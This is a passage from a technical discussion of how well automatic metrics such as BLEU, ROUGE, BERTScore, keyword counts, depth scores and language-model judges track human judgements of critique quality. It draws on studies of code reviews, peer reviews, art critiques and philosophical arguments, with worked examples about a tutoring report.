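ROUGE ranks A last, as a careful reader would, but it can't distinguish B from C. The longest common subsequence is "no control group marks app users the" for B and "control group marks 8 points the app" for C. ROUGE gives every matched word the same weight, so B's match on "no", which the whole objection depends on, counts no more than C's match on "8" or "points", which come from its false claim about a comparison with the control group.

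BLEU does no better. Neither critique shares a 4-gram with the reference, so both score zero without smoothing. BLEU limited to 2-grams gives B 0.15 and C 0.16.

BERTScore would have trouble with C for a similar reason. Its recall averages over all the tokens in the reference, about 39 here. Even if the best match for "no" fell from 1 to 0, recall would fall by only about 0.03 before rescaling. The embeddings of the surrounding words would also shift slightly, since they depend on context, but the two critiques share most of their wording. None of the three metrics uses the tutoring report, so whether there was a control group does not affect the scores.

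### BLEU against human grades of code reviews

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues tested overlap metrics on their 5,164 generated code reviews. Each of the 1,291 code changes had one human review as its reference. Three researchers graded every generated review from 1 to 5 by how closely it matched the reference. They worked in three batches and settled disagreements after each. Their agreement before discussion, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, rose from 0.66 to 0.76.

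| Grade | Meaning | Reviews | Median BLEU (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrelated to the reference | 4,690 | 1.94 |
| 2 | Loosely related | 323 | 5.12 |
| 3 | Makes some of the reference's points | 63 | 6.95 |
| 4 | Same meaning, different wording | 49 | 8.62 |
| 5 | Identical to the reference | 39 | 100 |

The medians rise with the grade, but the scores overlap heavily. Some reviews with a grade of 1 scored as high as 70.71 on BLEU, while no review with a grade of 3 scored above 48.11. One of the reviews that scored 70.71 was the comment "stringbuilder?", for which the reference was "swallow?", a complaint that the code catches an error and then ignores it. The two comments share only the question mark, which is half of the tokens in each. "Unnecessary call to super" scored only 17.53 against the reference "We don't need super here", although the graders gave it a 4.

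Over all 5,164 reviews, the Spearman correlation with the human grades was 0.22 for BLEU, 0.25 for ROUGE, and 0.21 for METEOR, which also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. The researchers proposed two alternatives. One compares embeddings of the whole generated review and the whole reference, and its correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.38 depending on the embedding model. The other gives both texts to a language model, along with the five grade definitions the human graders used. Its correlation was 0.47 with ChatGPT-4o and 0.49 with DeepSeek-Coder.

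These correlations need careful interpretation because 91% of the reviews share the lowest grade. With so many ties, a metric that gives every review a different score can't exceed a Spearman correlation of about 0.50, even if it ranks every better-graded review above every worse-graded one. Against that limit, the best embedding model's 0.38 is respectable, but BLEU's 0.22 is still weak. The limit doesn't apply to the language models, whose whole-number grades can tie where the human grades tie, and this may explain some of their lead over the embeddings.

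Jiang and colleagues also report that ChatGPT gave exactly the human grade 80% of the time, but giving every review a 1 would have been right 91% of the time. Picking out the rare good reviews is much harder. When the researchers used embedding similarity to predict grades, only 8% of the reviews predicted to get a 4 had received a 4 from people.

The study favors BLEU in one way, because its graders assumed that the reference was right and did not assess the code, so a sound comment about a different fault got a 1. The 0.22 therefore measures how well BLEU detects similarity in meaning, which it is supposed to be good at, not whether that similarity indicates quality. When Naik and colleagues had people rate code reviews for relevance to the code change, overlap metrics correlated with the ratings at only about 0 to 0.21.

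### Peer reviews and meta-reviews

For reviews of whole papers, the evidence is less direct. In *TreeReview*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) generated reviews of 80 machine-learning papers with several systems, including a new one. ROUGE and BERTScore barely distinguished the systems, but experienced reviewers who compared pairs of reviews for 20 of the papers preferred the new system's reviews to its competitors' in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The two reviewers assigned to each pair usually agreed (kappa = 0.70). Chang and colleagues did not calculate a correlation between the metrics and these preferences, but metrics that give every system nearly the same score can't reflect such strong preferences well.

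They also compared generated reviews with human reviews of a different paper, and BERTScore fell by only about 2 points out of 100. *Do Methods Support the Claims?* (2026) made the same kind of comparison and reached a more favourable conclusion, because BERTScore was higher for the right paper's review in every case. The two results are compatible if the drop is small but consistent. In that case, BERTScore can help catch reviews matched to the wrong paper in a dataset, but this doesn't show that it measures quality, because even a very poor review is usually about the right paper.

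A meta-review is an editor's summary of several reviews of a paper. Overlap metrics might do better on meta-reviews because writing one is a kind of summarisation. In *Prompting LLMs to Compose Meta-Review Drafts from Peer-Review Narratives of Scholarly Manuscripts*, Karmaker Santu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) had ten researchers rate 480 generated meta-reviews for 40 papers. They left out ROUGE and BERTScore because earlier studies had found both misleading. That may well be right, but the study therefore doesn't show how well either metric tracks human ratings of meta-reviews.

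### How the metrics do on other texts

Doubts about overlap metrics long predate generated critiques. In 2017, Novikova and colleagues found that a wide range of metrics only weakly reflected human judgement and that the results varied by task and dataset. Reiter's 2018 review of BLEU, which covered 284 correlations from 34 papers, supported using it to compare translation systems during development, but not to evaluate other kinds of text or to judge single texts.

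Scialom and Hill (2021), in *BEAMetrics*, later ran the same metrics on 11 sets of human ratings. These are some of their Pearson correlations with ratings of correctness, using all the available references:

| Task | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing data in words | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Captions for photographs | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Translation | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
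| News summaries | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Answers to open questions | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Scialom and Hill argue that metrics do worse when a task has many different good answers or requires more general knowledge. Critiques have both properties, so they should fall near the bottom of this table. This doesn't fully explain the ranking, though, because translation has a fairly narrow range of good answers and still ranks low.

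The older figures look far better for whole translation systems. Over 16 German-to-English systems from 2018, Zhang and colleagues found correlations with human judgement of 0.97 for BLEU and 0.999 for BERTScore. The 2019 translation results showed that averaging and a few outlying systems can produce such high correlations, so they are little guide to how well a metric judges single texts. Small differences between systems' scores are also hard to interpret. Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, studied models that write one-line Python programs. When two models' scores were less than 5 points apart, none of the six metrics tested reliably identified the model that programmers preferred.

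Overlap can still work well when a reference determines what a good text should contain. A debate, for example, has a limited set of main arguments that a good summary must include. In *FREDSum* (2023), a study of summaries of French political debates, ROUGE-L and BERTScore both correlated at 0.69 with human ratings of how informative a summary was, but at only 0.37 and 0.53, respectively, with ratings of readability.

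Newer work has not overturned these findings. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) found that studies often report no correlation, or inconsistent correlations, between metrics and human judgement. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), most existing metrics had a low to moderate correlation with human ratings of whether simplified legal sentences kept their meaning. BERTScore was among the best, but it gave a higher score than people did in 82% of cases, which would let through simplifications that change the law's meaning. In their 2026 survey of generated peer reviews, Wu and colleagues say that reference-based metrics may penalise valid feedback for being phrased differently from the reference.

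### One work, many sound critiques

A valid comment can score low because it makes a different criticism from the reference, not only because it uses different words. In an example from Naik and colleagues, a code change converts an identifier to text with a function called ToHexString() and checks whether the result is all zeros. The human reviewer wondered whether calling this function would slow the program down. A model's comment instead described the check itself as odd, since an identifier of all zeros is uncommon, and suggested checking for a missing or empty value. Naik and colleagues consider both comments valid, but the model's got a BLEU score of 0.0458, which is very low whether the scale runs to 1 or to 100.

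The same thing can happen with the tutoring report. Suppose a fourth critique, D, reads, "The later test may have been easier." This is a serious objection, because an easier test would raise the average mark even if nobody had learned anything. D's ROUGE-1 score is 0.13 and its ROUGE-L score is 0.09, both lower than the scores for A's nitpicks. D is short, which lowers its recall, and the only words it shares with the reference are "the", "may" and "have".

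Even a metric that compares meaning perfectly can correlate weakly with soundness if the reference critique omits some of a paper's faults. Suppose a paper has ten equally serious faults and the reference critique names one. Half of the generated critiques each name one of the ten faults at random, and the other half make false complaints. The metric gives a 1 to any critique that makes the same point as the reference and a 0 to all the others. No false complaint gets a 1, but only one in ten sound critiques does, so the correlation between the metric and soundness is 0.23.

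So a metric can measure the similarity between critiques perfectly and still be a poor measure of their quality. This is less of a problem in translation because the source sentence largely determines what the translator has to say. When a paper has many faults, a critic can choose which ones to discuss, and a short critique has to leave most of them out.

### More references

One remedy is to collect more reference critiques and score each generated critique against all of them. In the ten-fault model, the ideal metric's correlation rises from 0.23 to 0.42 when the references cover three different faults, to 0.58 when they cover five, and to 1 when they cover all ten.

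In Scialom and Hill's results, the gain depends on the task. Using all the references instead of one raised BLEU's correlation from 0.32 to 0.52 for photo captions and from 0.30 to 0.48 for simplified sentences. For news summaries it rose only from 0.07 to 0.12, and ROUGE-1's correlation on the same summaries fell slightly, from 0.18 to 0.17. A few captions may cover most of what people would say about a photograph, but covering all the good ways to summarise an article is harder.

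Peer review seems well suited to using multiple references because a paper usually has several reviews. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada et al., 2026) compared each generated review with all the human reviews of the same paper. But human reviews overlap little, with BERTScores of about 12 to 18 out of 100 against one another. Three or four of them therefore probably leave out many sound criticisms. The problem is worse in code review, where standard datasets often have just one reference per change.

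More references also help bad critiques. If three reviewers mention the control group in different words, a false critique that mentions it has three chances to match their wording. Extra references reduce the penalty for making an unusual point, but they don't stop a false critique from scoring well by using the right vocabulary.

### Better references

Some references are poor. Naik and colleagues had raters score both the human reference reviews and the generated ones from 1 to 5. The references averaged 2.13 for relevance, barely above the nine systems' average of 1.99. GPT-3.5, the best of the systems and now a very old model, averaged 2.90. A metric that rewards similarity to these references would penalise GPT-3.5's reviews for being better than them.

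Replacing careless references with expert ones would remove this penalty and make a high score more meaningful, because a critique that closely matched an expert's would probably be good. But an expert's critique still includes only some of the points worth making. The reference in the ten-fault model already names a real and serious fault, yet the correlation is only 0.23. The tutoring reference also makes two strong points, but ROUGE doesn't distinguish B from C.

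### Matching meaning instead of words

Semantic matching helps with paraphrases. In Jiang and colleagues' examples, the best embedding model gave "Unnecessary call to super" a similarity of 0.51 to its reference and "stringbuilder?" only 0.22, whereas BLEU ranked them the other way round. But a poorly chosen embedding model can do worse than counting words. CodeBERT, a 2020 model for programming languages, was the one that reached only 0.12.

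BERTScore behaves more like a word-counting metric than its design suggests. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compared pairs of feedback comments on student writing and found that BERTScore correlated at 0.78 with BLEU and 0.88 with ROUGE-L. This suggests that switching from ROUGE-L to BERTScore would often leave the ranking mostly unchanged, though it doesn't show which metric is closest to human ratings. Naik and colleagues also cite a 2021 analysis by Hanna and Bojar, which found that BERTScore can fail when a text contains errors but resembles the reference in wording and style, as Critique C does.

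A language model that is given the critique and the reference together has a better chance of detecting the problem with C. According to the reference, there was no control group, but according to C, the author chose one badly, and a capable model can detect the contradiction. Jiang and colleagues make a similar argument for their second method. Embedding models process the two texts separately and may miss how they relate, whereas ChatGPT can compare them directly. This takes more computation, because every comparison needs its own call to the language model, while a program can compute each embedding once and reuse it.

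But the language model would catch C only because this reference happens to mention the missing control group. If the reference had covered only the pupils who chose to sign up, nothing in it would contradict C. D would still get a low score, because the reference doesn't mention the difficulty of the tests. The ideal metric in the ten-fault model already captures meaning perfectly, so better language models can't raise its correlation above 0.23. A scorer would need to check D's objection against the tutoring report itself to give it proper credit.

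## Counting topics, and why counts miss depth

A topic count measures the share of a fixed list of topics that a critique mentions. It needs no reference critique, so a critic can get credit for a sound objection that nobody else raised. But it only checks whether a topic is mentioned, so a critique can score well even if its facts are wrong or its points don't matter to the work.

### Mention, truth and importance

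Suppose an evaluator lists six topics for critiques of the tutoring report, and a program searches each critique for a few words related to each topic. Critique A consists of nitpicks, B correctly objects that the report has no control group, and C wrongly objects to how the author chose the control group. D makes a short but serious objection that the later test may have been easier.

| Topic | Search words | A | B | C | D |
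|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | control group, randomised | | yes | yes | |
| Sample | sample, participants | yes | | | |
| Measurement | test, exam | | | | yes |
| Figures | figure, axes | yes | | | |
| Writing | informal, wording | yes | | | |
| Earlier research | cite, earlier research | yes | | | |
| Score | | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A scores four times as high as B because A makes four small remarks while B develops one large one. C gets the same score as B even though C's objection is false. Counting topics does better than ROUGE on D, which ROUGE scored far below B for raising a different problem. Here D and B get the same score.

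The search also misses topics that a critic raises in other words. The reference critique points out that the pupils chose to sign up, which is a problem with the sample, but it contains neither "sample" nor "participants", so it also scores 0.17. The sentence "The control group, sample, test, figure, wording and earlier research all need attention" scores a perfect 1, although it is useless as a critique because it doesn't say what is wrong with any of them.

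One possible fix is to give important topics more weight. If study design counted five times as much as each other topic, B would score 5/10 and A 4/10. But C would also score 5/10, because a topic gets the same weight whether the remarks about it are true or false.

### Four automated scores for art critiques

Yu and colleagues tested weighted and unweighted counts on 4,405 critiques. Each of their 15 models wrote critiques of 294 artworks, with five failures in total. The models received the image, title, artist and culture, and instructions to cover all five levels of understanding, from visible features (level 1) to philosophical aesthetics (level 5). The topic lists contain 25 to 30 topics for each of the six traditions, 165 in all. The Chinese list, for example, runs from composition and brush techniques to *yijing*, or "artistic conception", at level 5.

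A program then computed four scores:

keyword coverage = topics found / topics on the tradition's list

semantic alignment = cosine(critique, tradition's vocabulary)

depth score = (1 × L₁ + 2 × L₂ + 3 × L₃ + 4 × L₄ + 5 × L₅)/15

linguistic quality = min(1, characters/2,000) × sentences/(sentences + 3)

Semantic alignment represents the critique and the vocabulary as lists of word weights. A word weighs more if it occurs often in the text and less if it is common across texts. In the depth score, each L is 1 if the program finds a keyword for that level and 0 otherwise. Level 5 has a weight of 5/15 and level 1 a weight of 1/15. The program then converts each score to a scale from 1 to 5.

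The depth score depends only on which levels a critique mentions. A few words about colour and brushwork score 3/15, and so does a long, original reading of a painting's symbolism that keeps to level 3. One keyword from each level scores the maximum. For example, a generated critique of Shen Zhou's *Farewell at Jingjiang* calls the painting's "overall artistic conception" profound without explaining how. That phrase names a level 5 topic, so it can score a third of the maximum by itself. Yu and colleagues' definition of the topic requires a discussion of mood or atmosphere, but a keyword search can't check for one.

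The linguistic quality score has a similar weakness. It is meant to expose fluent but shallow writing, yet it measures only length and the number of sentences. A 2,000-character text with 10 sentences scores 0.77, and splitting it into 30 sentences would raise the score to 0.91.

Even the two keyword scores are inconsistent with each other. Coverage averaged 4.12 on the 5-point scale, so the program found about 78% of the listed topics. A critique with that many topics must touch at least four levels, which would give it a depth score of at least 3.67. But depth averaged only 3.02, so the two scores must use different keyword lists or rules. Topic counts therefore depend a good deal on which keywords were chosen.

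### Agreement with people and agreement with a judge

Yu and colleagues compared the automated scores with human experts' scores on 450 critiques and with a language-model judge's scores on another set of 4,405. The experts and the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored coverage, cultural alignment, depth, accuracy and writing quality, and both had an expert's critique of the same artwork for comparison.

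| Automated score | Pearson's r with human scores, 450 critiques | ICC with the judge, 4,405 critiques | Average gap from the judge, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword coverage | 0.53 | 0.02 | +0.85 |
| Semantic alignment | 0.44 | 0.17 | −1.07 |
| Depth score | 0.51 | 0.18 | −0.89 |
| Linguistic quality | 0.27 | −0.17 | −0.47 |

The metrics correlate moderately with human scores, and coverage correlates best. A keyword count should follow these scores to some extent, because the experts were partly instructed to reward breadth. They judged whether a critique covered the same ground as the expert's, and the instruction for depth also referred to the five levels. Because each metric has only one correlation with human scores, we cannot tell whether the depth score follows depth any better than it follows, say, writing quality.

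### How 0.53 and 0.02 can both hold

The two figures for coverage come from different statistics, different critiques and different markers. The statistics are the easiest difference to examine. As with the lenient judge, a constant gap between two sets of scores lowers the ICC but leaves Pearson's r unchanged. In a large sample with two markers,

ICC ≈ 2 × covariance/(variance₁ + variance₂ + gap²)

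Suppose coverage and the judge's marks each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and correlate at 0.53. The ICC would also be 0.53 if their averages were equal, but the actual gap of 0.85 points would lower it to 0.22.

That is a large drop, but the ICC is 0.02. For the gap alone to lower it that far, both sets of scores would need a standard deviation of only about 0.12. The judge's marks vary more than that, since the 15 models' average coverage marks already have a standard deviation of 0.33. If the standard deviations are nearer 0.5, an ICC of 0.02 implies a correlation of about 0.05 between keyword coverage and the judge's marks. The keyword count therefore tracked the experts' scores on one set of critiques but hardly tracked the judge's marks on the other, and the rest of the difference probably comes from the critiques or the markers.

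Linguistic quality is an even clearer example. A gap between averages can pull an ICC towards 0 but can't make it negative, because the ICC takes its sign from the covariance. Critiques with a higher linguistic quality score therefore tended to get slightly higher scores from people in one set and slightly lower scores from the judge in the other.

It is also unclear which of the judge's marks went into these ICCs. Yu and colleagues say they compared each metric with the judge's average over all five dimensions, but the judge's average differs from row to row, from 3.27 for coverage to 4.32 for linguistic quality, so each metric was evidently paired with a different mark. The 3.27 for coverage doesn't match the main results either, where the judge's coverage marks average about 4.0 over the 15 models.

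### Do the scores measure different constructs?

Yu and colleagues conclude from the low ICCs that the automated scores and the judge's marks measure different constructs. The ICC is the wrong statistic for this, because a difference of scale alone is enough to lower it. Readings from a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer measure the same thing and correlate perfectly, but they would have a poor ICC.

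Their conclusion may still be right. Searching for the phrase "artistic conception" is plainly different from asking whether the critic has explained it. The judge's marks also suggest that a model can have good coverage without being equally accurate. Qwen3-VL-235B tied for the best coverage of the 15 models and had the best mark for depth, but it came ninth for accuracy. Across the 15 models, the judge's average marks for coverage correlate at 0.91 with its marks for depth and at 0.60 with its marks for accuracy. Broader critiques were therefore usually deeper too, at least when averaged by model and scored by a judge that gave both marks at the same time.

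A better test would use the experts' existing ratings, which cover the five dimensions separately. If the automated depth score measures depth, it should correlate more strongly with the experts' ratings of depth than with their ratings of writing quality, even among critiques of similar length.

The results also don't show that the judge agrees with people more closely than a keyword count does. On 155 of the human-scored critiques, the judge's Spearman correlation with the experts' scores was 0.45 (95% interval roughly 0.31 to 0.57). Keyword coverage had a Pearson correlation of 0.53 over all 450 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.59). The count did about as well without using the expert's critique or the picture, but the coefficients and samples differ, so this doesn't prove that counting works better.

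### Two judges and a calibration curve

Yu and colleagues tried pairs of judges before settling on one. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 had an ICC of −0.50 on 150 critiques, and a Claude Sonnet model and GPT-5 had one of 0.12. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to the judges' different scales, but a difference in strictness can't make an ICC negative. An ICC of −0.50 requires a correlation of −0.5 or lower, so critiques that one judge marked high tended to get low marks from the other.

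An ICC of −0.50 would be remarkable for two leading models, and it conflicts with other figures in the paper. The two judges' average marks were 3.42 and 4.09, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.23. Those values limit the ICC to between about −0.16 and 0.16, whatever the correlation. Either the 150 critiques were very different from the ones behind those averages, or there is a mistake somewhere. The −0.50 is therefore weak evidence about how far judges disagree in general.

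Yu and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve to bring the judge's average mark S closer to the human scores:

calibrated score = 1 + 4/(1 + e^−(aS + b))

They chose a and b on 295 human-scored critiques and tested the curve on the remaining 155. The mean absolute error fell by 1.7%, from 0.454 to 0.446 points. The experts scored in half-point steps, so an improvement of 0.008 is negligible. For Islamic and Indian art, the errors grew by about 6%. A rising curve also can't change the order of the critiques, so the judge ranked them no better than before. It is also unclear whether 0.446 is good without a simple baseline, such as the error from giving every critique the average human score.

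### What a deep critique of an argument does

Yu and colleagues score depth by subject, so philosophy counts as deeper than brushwork. But a critic can write perceptively about brushwork or superficially about philosophy. One of the study's best critiques, which scored 4.80 out of 5, identifies the particular strokes in a landscape by Wang Jian and connects them to an older landscape tradition.

For arguments, a more natural way to think about a critique's depth is whether it addresses the claims the conclusion depends on or only peripheral points. Cooper and colleagues' rubric has no dimension called depth, but the product of its centrality and strength scores, each from 0 to 1, comes close to this idea.

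In the rubric, centrality is how much a position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false. In one example, the position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X would cut the chance of Z to 50%, a loss of a third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3.

Multiplying centrality by strength correctly gives 0 to a complete refutation of an irrelevant aside, which has a strength of 1 and a centrality of 0. Averaging them would give it 0.5.

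The product of centrality and strength also avoids a dispute about what a critique is aiming at. Suppose a critic argues that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails some important criterion. Approval voting does fail the criterion, but the criterion turns out to be unimportant. One rater may see the critique as a failed attack on the whole case for approval voting and give it high centrality and low strength. Another may see it as successfully proving a minor point and give it low centrality and high strength. Both ratings are reasonable, and both lead to a low product.

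The same thing happened with a real critique from the dataset arguing that approval voting still forces people to vote strategically. One rater gave it a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products were 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave it 0.35 overall. Cooper and colleagues therefore don't use differences in centrality or strength alone to score models.

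A third advantage is that padding does not raise the product of centrality and strength. Suppose that refuting X would destroy half of a position and refuting both X and Y would destroy all of it. A critique that refutes X has a centrality of 0.5 and a strength of 1. If the critic adds a worthless attack on Y, centrality rises to 1 and strength falls to 0.5, so the product stays at 0.5. A topic count would go up because the critique now mentions Y.

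The rubric is also strict about vague complaints. A critique should generally get a strength of 0 if its only complaint is that a position doesn't justify its claims. A remark that the author ignores "nuanced complexities", without naming any, is dead weight.

This approach doesn't carry over easily to art. A painting has no conclusion for a critic to refute, and a deep interpretation may not change how we judge the work's merits. "Depth" therefore probably means somewhat different things in different fields, and a metric that works for one kind of critique needs new evidence before anyone uses it for another.

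### The is/ought example

A well-known claim in philosophy is that nobody can derive a conclusion about what ought to happen from purely factual premises. One position in Cooper and colleagues' dataset tries to refute it with this argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

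Two critiques begin almost identically, granting that the argument is logically valid but denying that it gets from "is" to "ought". One objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". The other objects to premise 2, because the argument works only if that premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do, which is itself an "ought" claim.

The critique of premise 1 is wrong. The premise contains the word "ought", but it only reports what somebody believes, and a person who rejects all morality could accept it. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and gave the critique of premise 2 scores of 0.95, 1 and 1. All three gave both critiques a centrality of 1, because each would defeat the argument if it succeeded, so the overall scores differ only because one objection is right and the other is wrong.

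A topic count can't detect that difference. If the topics were validity, premise 1, premise 2 and the conclusion, each critique would get credit for validity and one premise. Giving the is/ought distinction extra weight wouldn't help, since both critiques are about it.

The example is hard for language models too. Claude Opus 4 gave the critique of premise 1 an overall score of 0.9 and a correctness of 1. In its written reasoning, it correctly classed the premise as grammatically descriptive, but then treated the "ought" inside Aunt Dahlia's belief as a hidden moral premise. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that adding worked examples to the prompt prevented some of these failures, but not all.

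### How well raters and models agree on arguments

Cooper and colleagues measure disagreement between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of their absolute differences. The overall score gets half the weight, and the product of centrality and strength gets the largest share of the other half. If a rater found a critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall score count.

On the 209 critiques that both Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, while those of GPT-5, the best model, differed by 0.208. Two other raters differed from Cooper by 0.159 and 0.151 on the critiques they shared with her, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5. All three raters were closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, but not by a wide margin.

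Up to six people also rated a random set of 52 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences in meetings. They were supposed to change a rating only because of an argument, not just because others disagreed. Individual raters differed from the average of the final ratings by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5 differed from it by 0.169. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because the average includes their own final ratings.

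Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the position or the critique, and discussion resolved nearly all of them, leaving three. One concerned a proposal to force every district to match a country's ethnic proportions, and a critique that appealed to people's right to choose where they live. Overall scores for this critique ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters couldn't agree whether anyone making the proposal would already have taken that right into account. Raters also found strength harder to judge precisely in the middle of the scale, between about 0.2 and 0.8, than at the ends, so a metric's small errors in that range may mean little.

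Cooper and colleagues tested how well models rank pairs of critiques of the same position. A model that puts a pair in the wrong order gets a penalty equal to the difference between the two human scores, so reversing a 0.45 and a 0.43 is penalised by only 0.02. Over 856 pairs, the average penalty was 0.080 for GPT-5, 0.083 for o3-pro and 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1. Random scores got an average penalty of 0.173, a little over twice GPT-5's. Some small models did no better than chance. Extra reasoning before the answer made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with it.

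These results date from September 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The results may also overstate how capable the models of the time were. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong, so a model could do fairly well by recognising the style. But the researchers also made the test harder by deliberately adding critiques on which the best models disagreed.

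### Depth as evidence

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, define the depth of a peer review by how well the reviewer supports each judgement. A language model splits the review into short units and labels each as a claim or a premise, meaning a reason or a piece of evidence. It then grades each premise 0 if it is vague, 1 if it refers to something in the paper and 2 if it refers to outside work. The premise ratio R is the share of units that are premises, S is the average grade divided by 2, and

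depth = 2 × R × S/(R + S)

In the paper's example, a review has one claim and three premises with grades of 0, 1 and 2. R is 0.75, S is 0.5 and depth is 0.6.

This is a stricter test than a topic count because a reviewer has to give reasons, but it doesn't measure whether a reason is true or the point is important. Critique B has three units. Its conclusion is that the rise doesn't show that the app worked, and its premises are that there was no control group (a grade of 1) and that marks often rise over a term (0, because it names no source). R is 0.67 and S is 0.25, so depth is 0.36. A nitpick with a citation can score higher. For "The axes need labels. Smith (2020) recommends labelling axes", R is 0.5 and S is 1, so depth is 0.67, nearly twice B's score.

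Phan and colleagues applied the depth score to reviews of 600 machine-learning papers, using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for the labelling. Human reviews averaged 0.493, and the five automated reviewers averaged between 0.339 and 0.483. TreeReview scored lowest, although experienced reviewers in Chang and colleagues' 2025 study had preferred its reviews to those of competing systems. The two results aren't directly comparable because Phan and colleagues ran TreeReview on a smaller model, but they are a reason to check the depth score against human ratings of depth. Fifteen senior researchers checked the individual labels on 25 papers but didn't rate the depth of whole reviews.

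### Distinct constructs or noisy measures?

Besides depth, PRISM's six metrics measure how well earlier research supports a review's comments on novelty, the share of known critical flaws the review finds, the share of known minor flaws it finds, whether it puts the critical flaws first, and how constructive it is. The six are almost uncorrelated. The largest correlation between any two is 0.193 in absolute value, and the correlation between depth and finding critical flaws is −0.006. Phan and colleagues conclude that each metric captures a distinct dimension of quality.

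Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, found the opposite pattern. They measured about 16,000 reviews from AI conferences between 2018 and 2025 in six ways:

- length in characters
- number of separate items
- number of requests to the authors
- number of explicit references to parts of the paper
- a model's score for how easily authors could act on the comments
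- a model's score for how specifically the comments refer to the paper

All six measures were positively correlated, which Kuznetsov and colleagues took as a sign that all six reflect a shared construct, review quality. They averaged the measures into one score and found that its median did not consistently decline over the years.

Length explains much of the conflict. Four of the six measures in the second study are totals, and a longer review has room for more items, requests and references. Suppose review length, requests per page and references per page vary independently and by the same amount on a logarithmic scale. The logarithms of total requests and total references would then correlate at 0.5, even though the two rates are unrelated. Most of PRISM's metrics are ratios or averages per comment, which largely removes this effect.

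The range of quality also matters. The reviews in the second study run from 30 to 28,000 characters. The lowest-scoring one reads, in full, "I will add it tomorrow", and the highest-scoring one fills ten pages and led the authors to offer the reviewer co-authorship. Nearly any two sensible measures would agree on which is better.

Length can't fully explain these results, however, because the two model-based scores are averages per item and they also correlated highly with each other. Kuznetsov and colleagues attribute this partly to both scores depending on whether an item contains a claim at all. The combined score also had a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with other researchers' overall ratings of 100 reviews, and of 0.5 to 0.8 with new ratings of the same reviews. But the new ratings covered how substantial a review is, among other things, so the raters may have been rewarding length too.

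PRISM's low correlations could come from noise in the metrics rather than from the metrics measuring distinct constructs. By the attenuation formula, two metrics with a reliability of 0.3 each and a true correlation of 0.6 would have an observed correlation of only 0.18, which is close to PRISM's maximum. Having thousands of reviews doesn't correct for this, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of the weakened correlation more precise.

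Some of the metrics appear to be noisy. Agreement between the researchers and the labelling model, measured by kappa, was 0.33 for both novelty and the severity of flaws, and between 0.12 and 0.49 for the five parts of constructiveness. Phan and colleagues point out that the researchers' and model's labels were almost always within one step of each other. But severity has only two levels, so its labels can't be more than one step apart, and on a three-level scale even random labels would be within one step 78% of the time.

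The novelty score also depends on which earlier papers a search finds. In the paper's example, an irrelevant search result lowered the scores of two comments by the same amount, although one praised a method as novel and the other called the same method unoriginal.

The score for putting critical flaws first averaged between 0.967 and 0.984 out of 1 for people and for every automated system, which leaves little variation for other metrics to correlate with. Its low correlations are therefore almost no evidence about whether it measures a separate skill.

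Some of PRISM's metrics may well measure different things, since finding flaws and explaining them politely are different abilities. To show this, researchers would need to score the same reviews twice, for example with two labelling models, and estimate each metric's reliability. If two metrics each had a reliability of 0.8 and correlated at 0.1, their true correlation would be only about 0.13, so noise could not plausibly explain the low correlation. With reliabilities of 0.2, the same 0.1 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.5. Phan and colleagues reran part of their data with a second model but did not adjust their correlations for reliability.

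## Matching a critique point by point

A topic count gives Critiques B and C the same credit, although B's objection is true and C's is false. Point matching compares each critique's claims with the facts and with a reference critique.

### Precision, recall and F1

The method starts by splitting the critique and the reference critique into points. Someone, or a language model, then labels the points, and the labels give three scores:

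point precision = sound points in the critique / all points in the critique

point recall = reference points that the critique also makes / all reference points

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

The reference critique of the tutoring report makes four points: there was no control group, nobody can tell whether marks would have risen anyway, the users chose to sign up, and such pupils may be keener than the rest. B makes three: there was no control group, marks often rise over a term, and a rise among users alone doesn't show that the app caused it. All three are sound, and the first and third match the reference's first and second.

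C also has three points, but only the remark that marks often rise over a term is true. The other two refer to a control group that doesn't exist. D has a single sound point, that the later test may have been easier.

| | A (nitpicks) | B (true) | C (false) | D (easier test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound points | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Point precision | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Reference points made | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
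| Point recall | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

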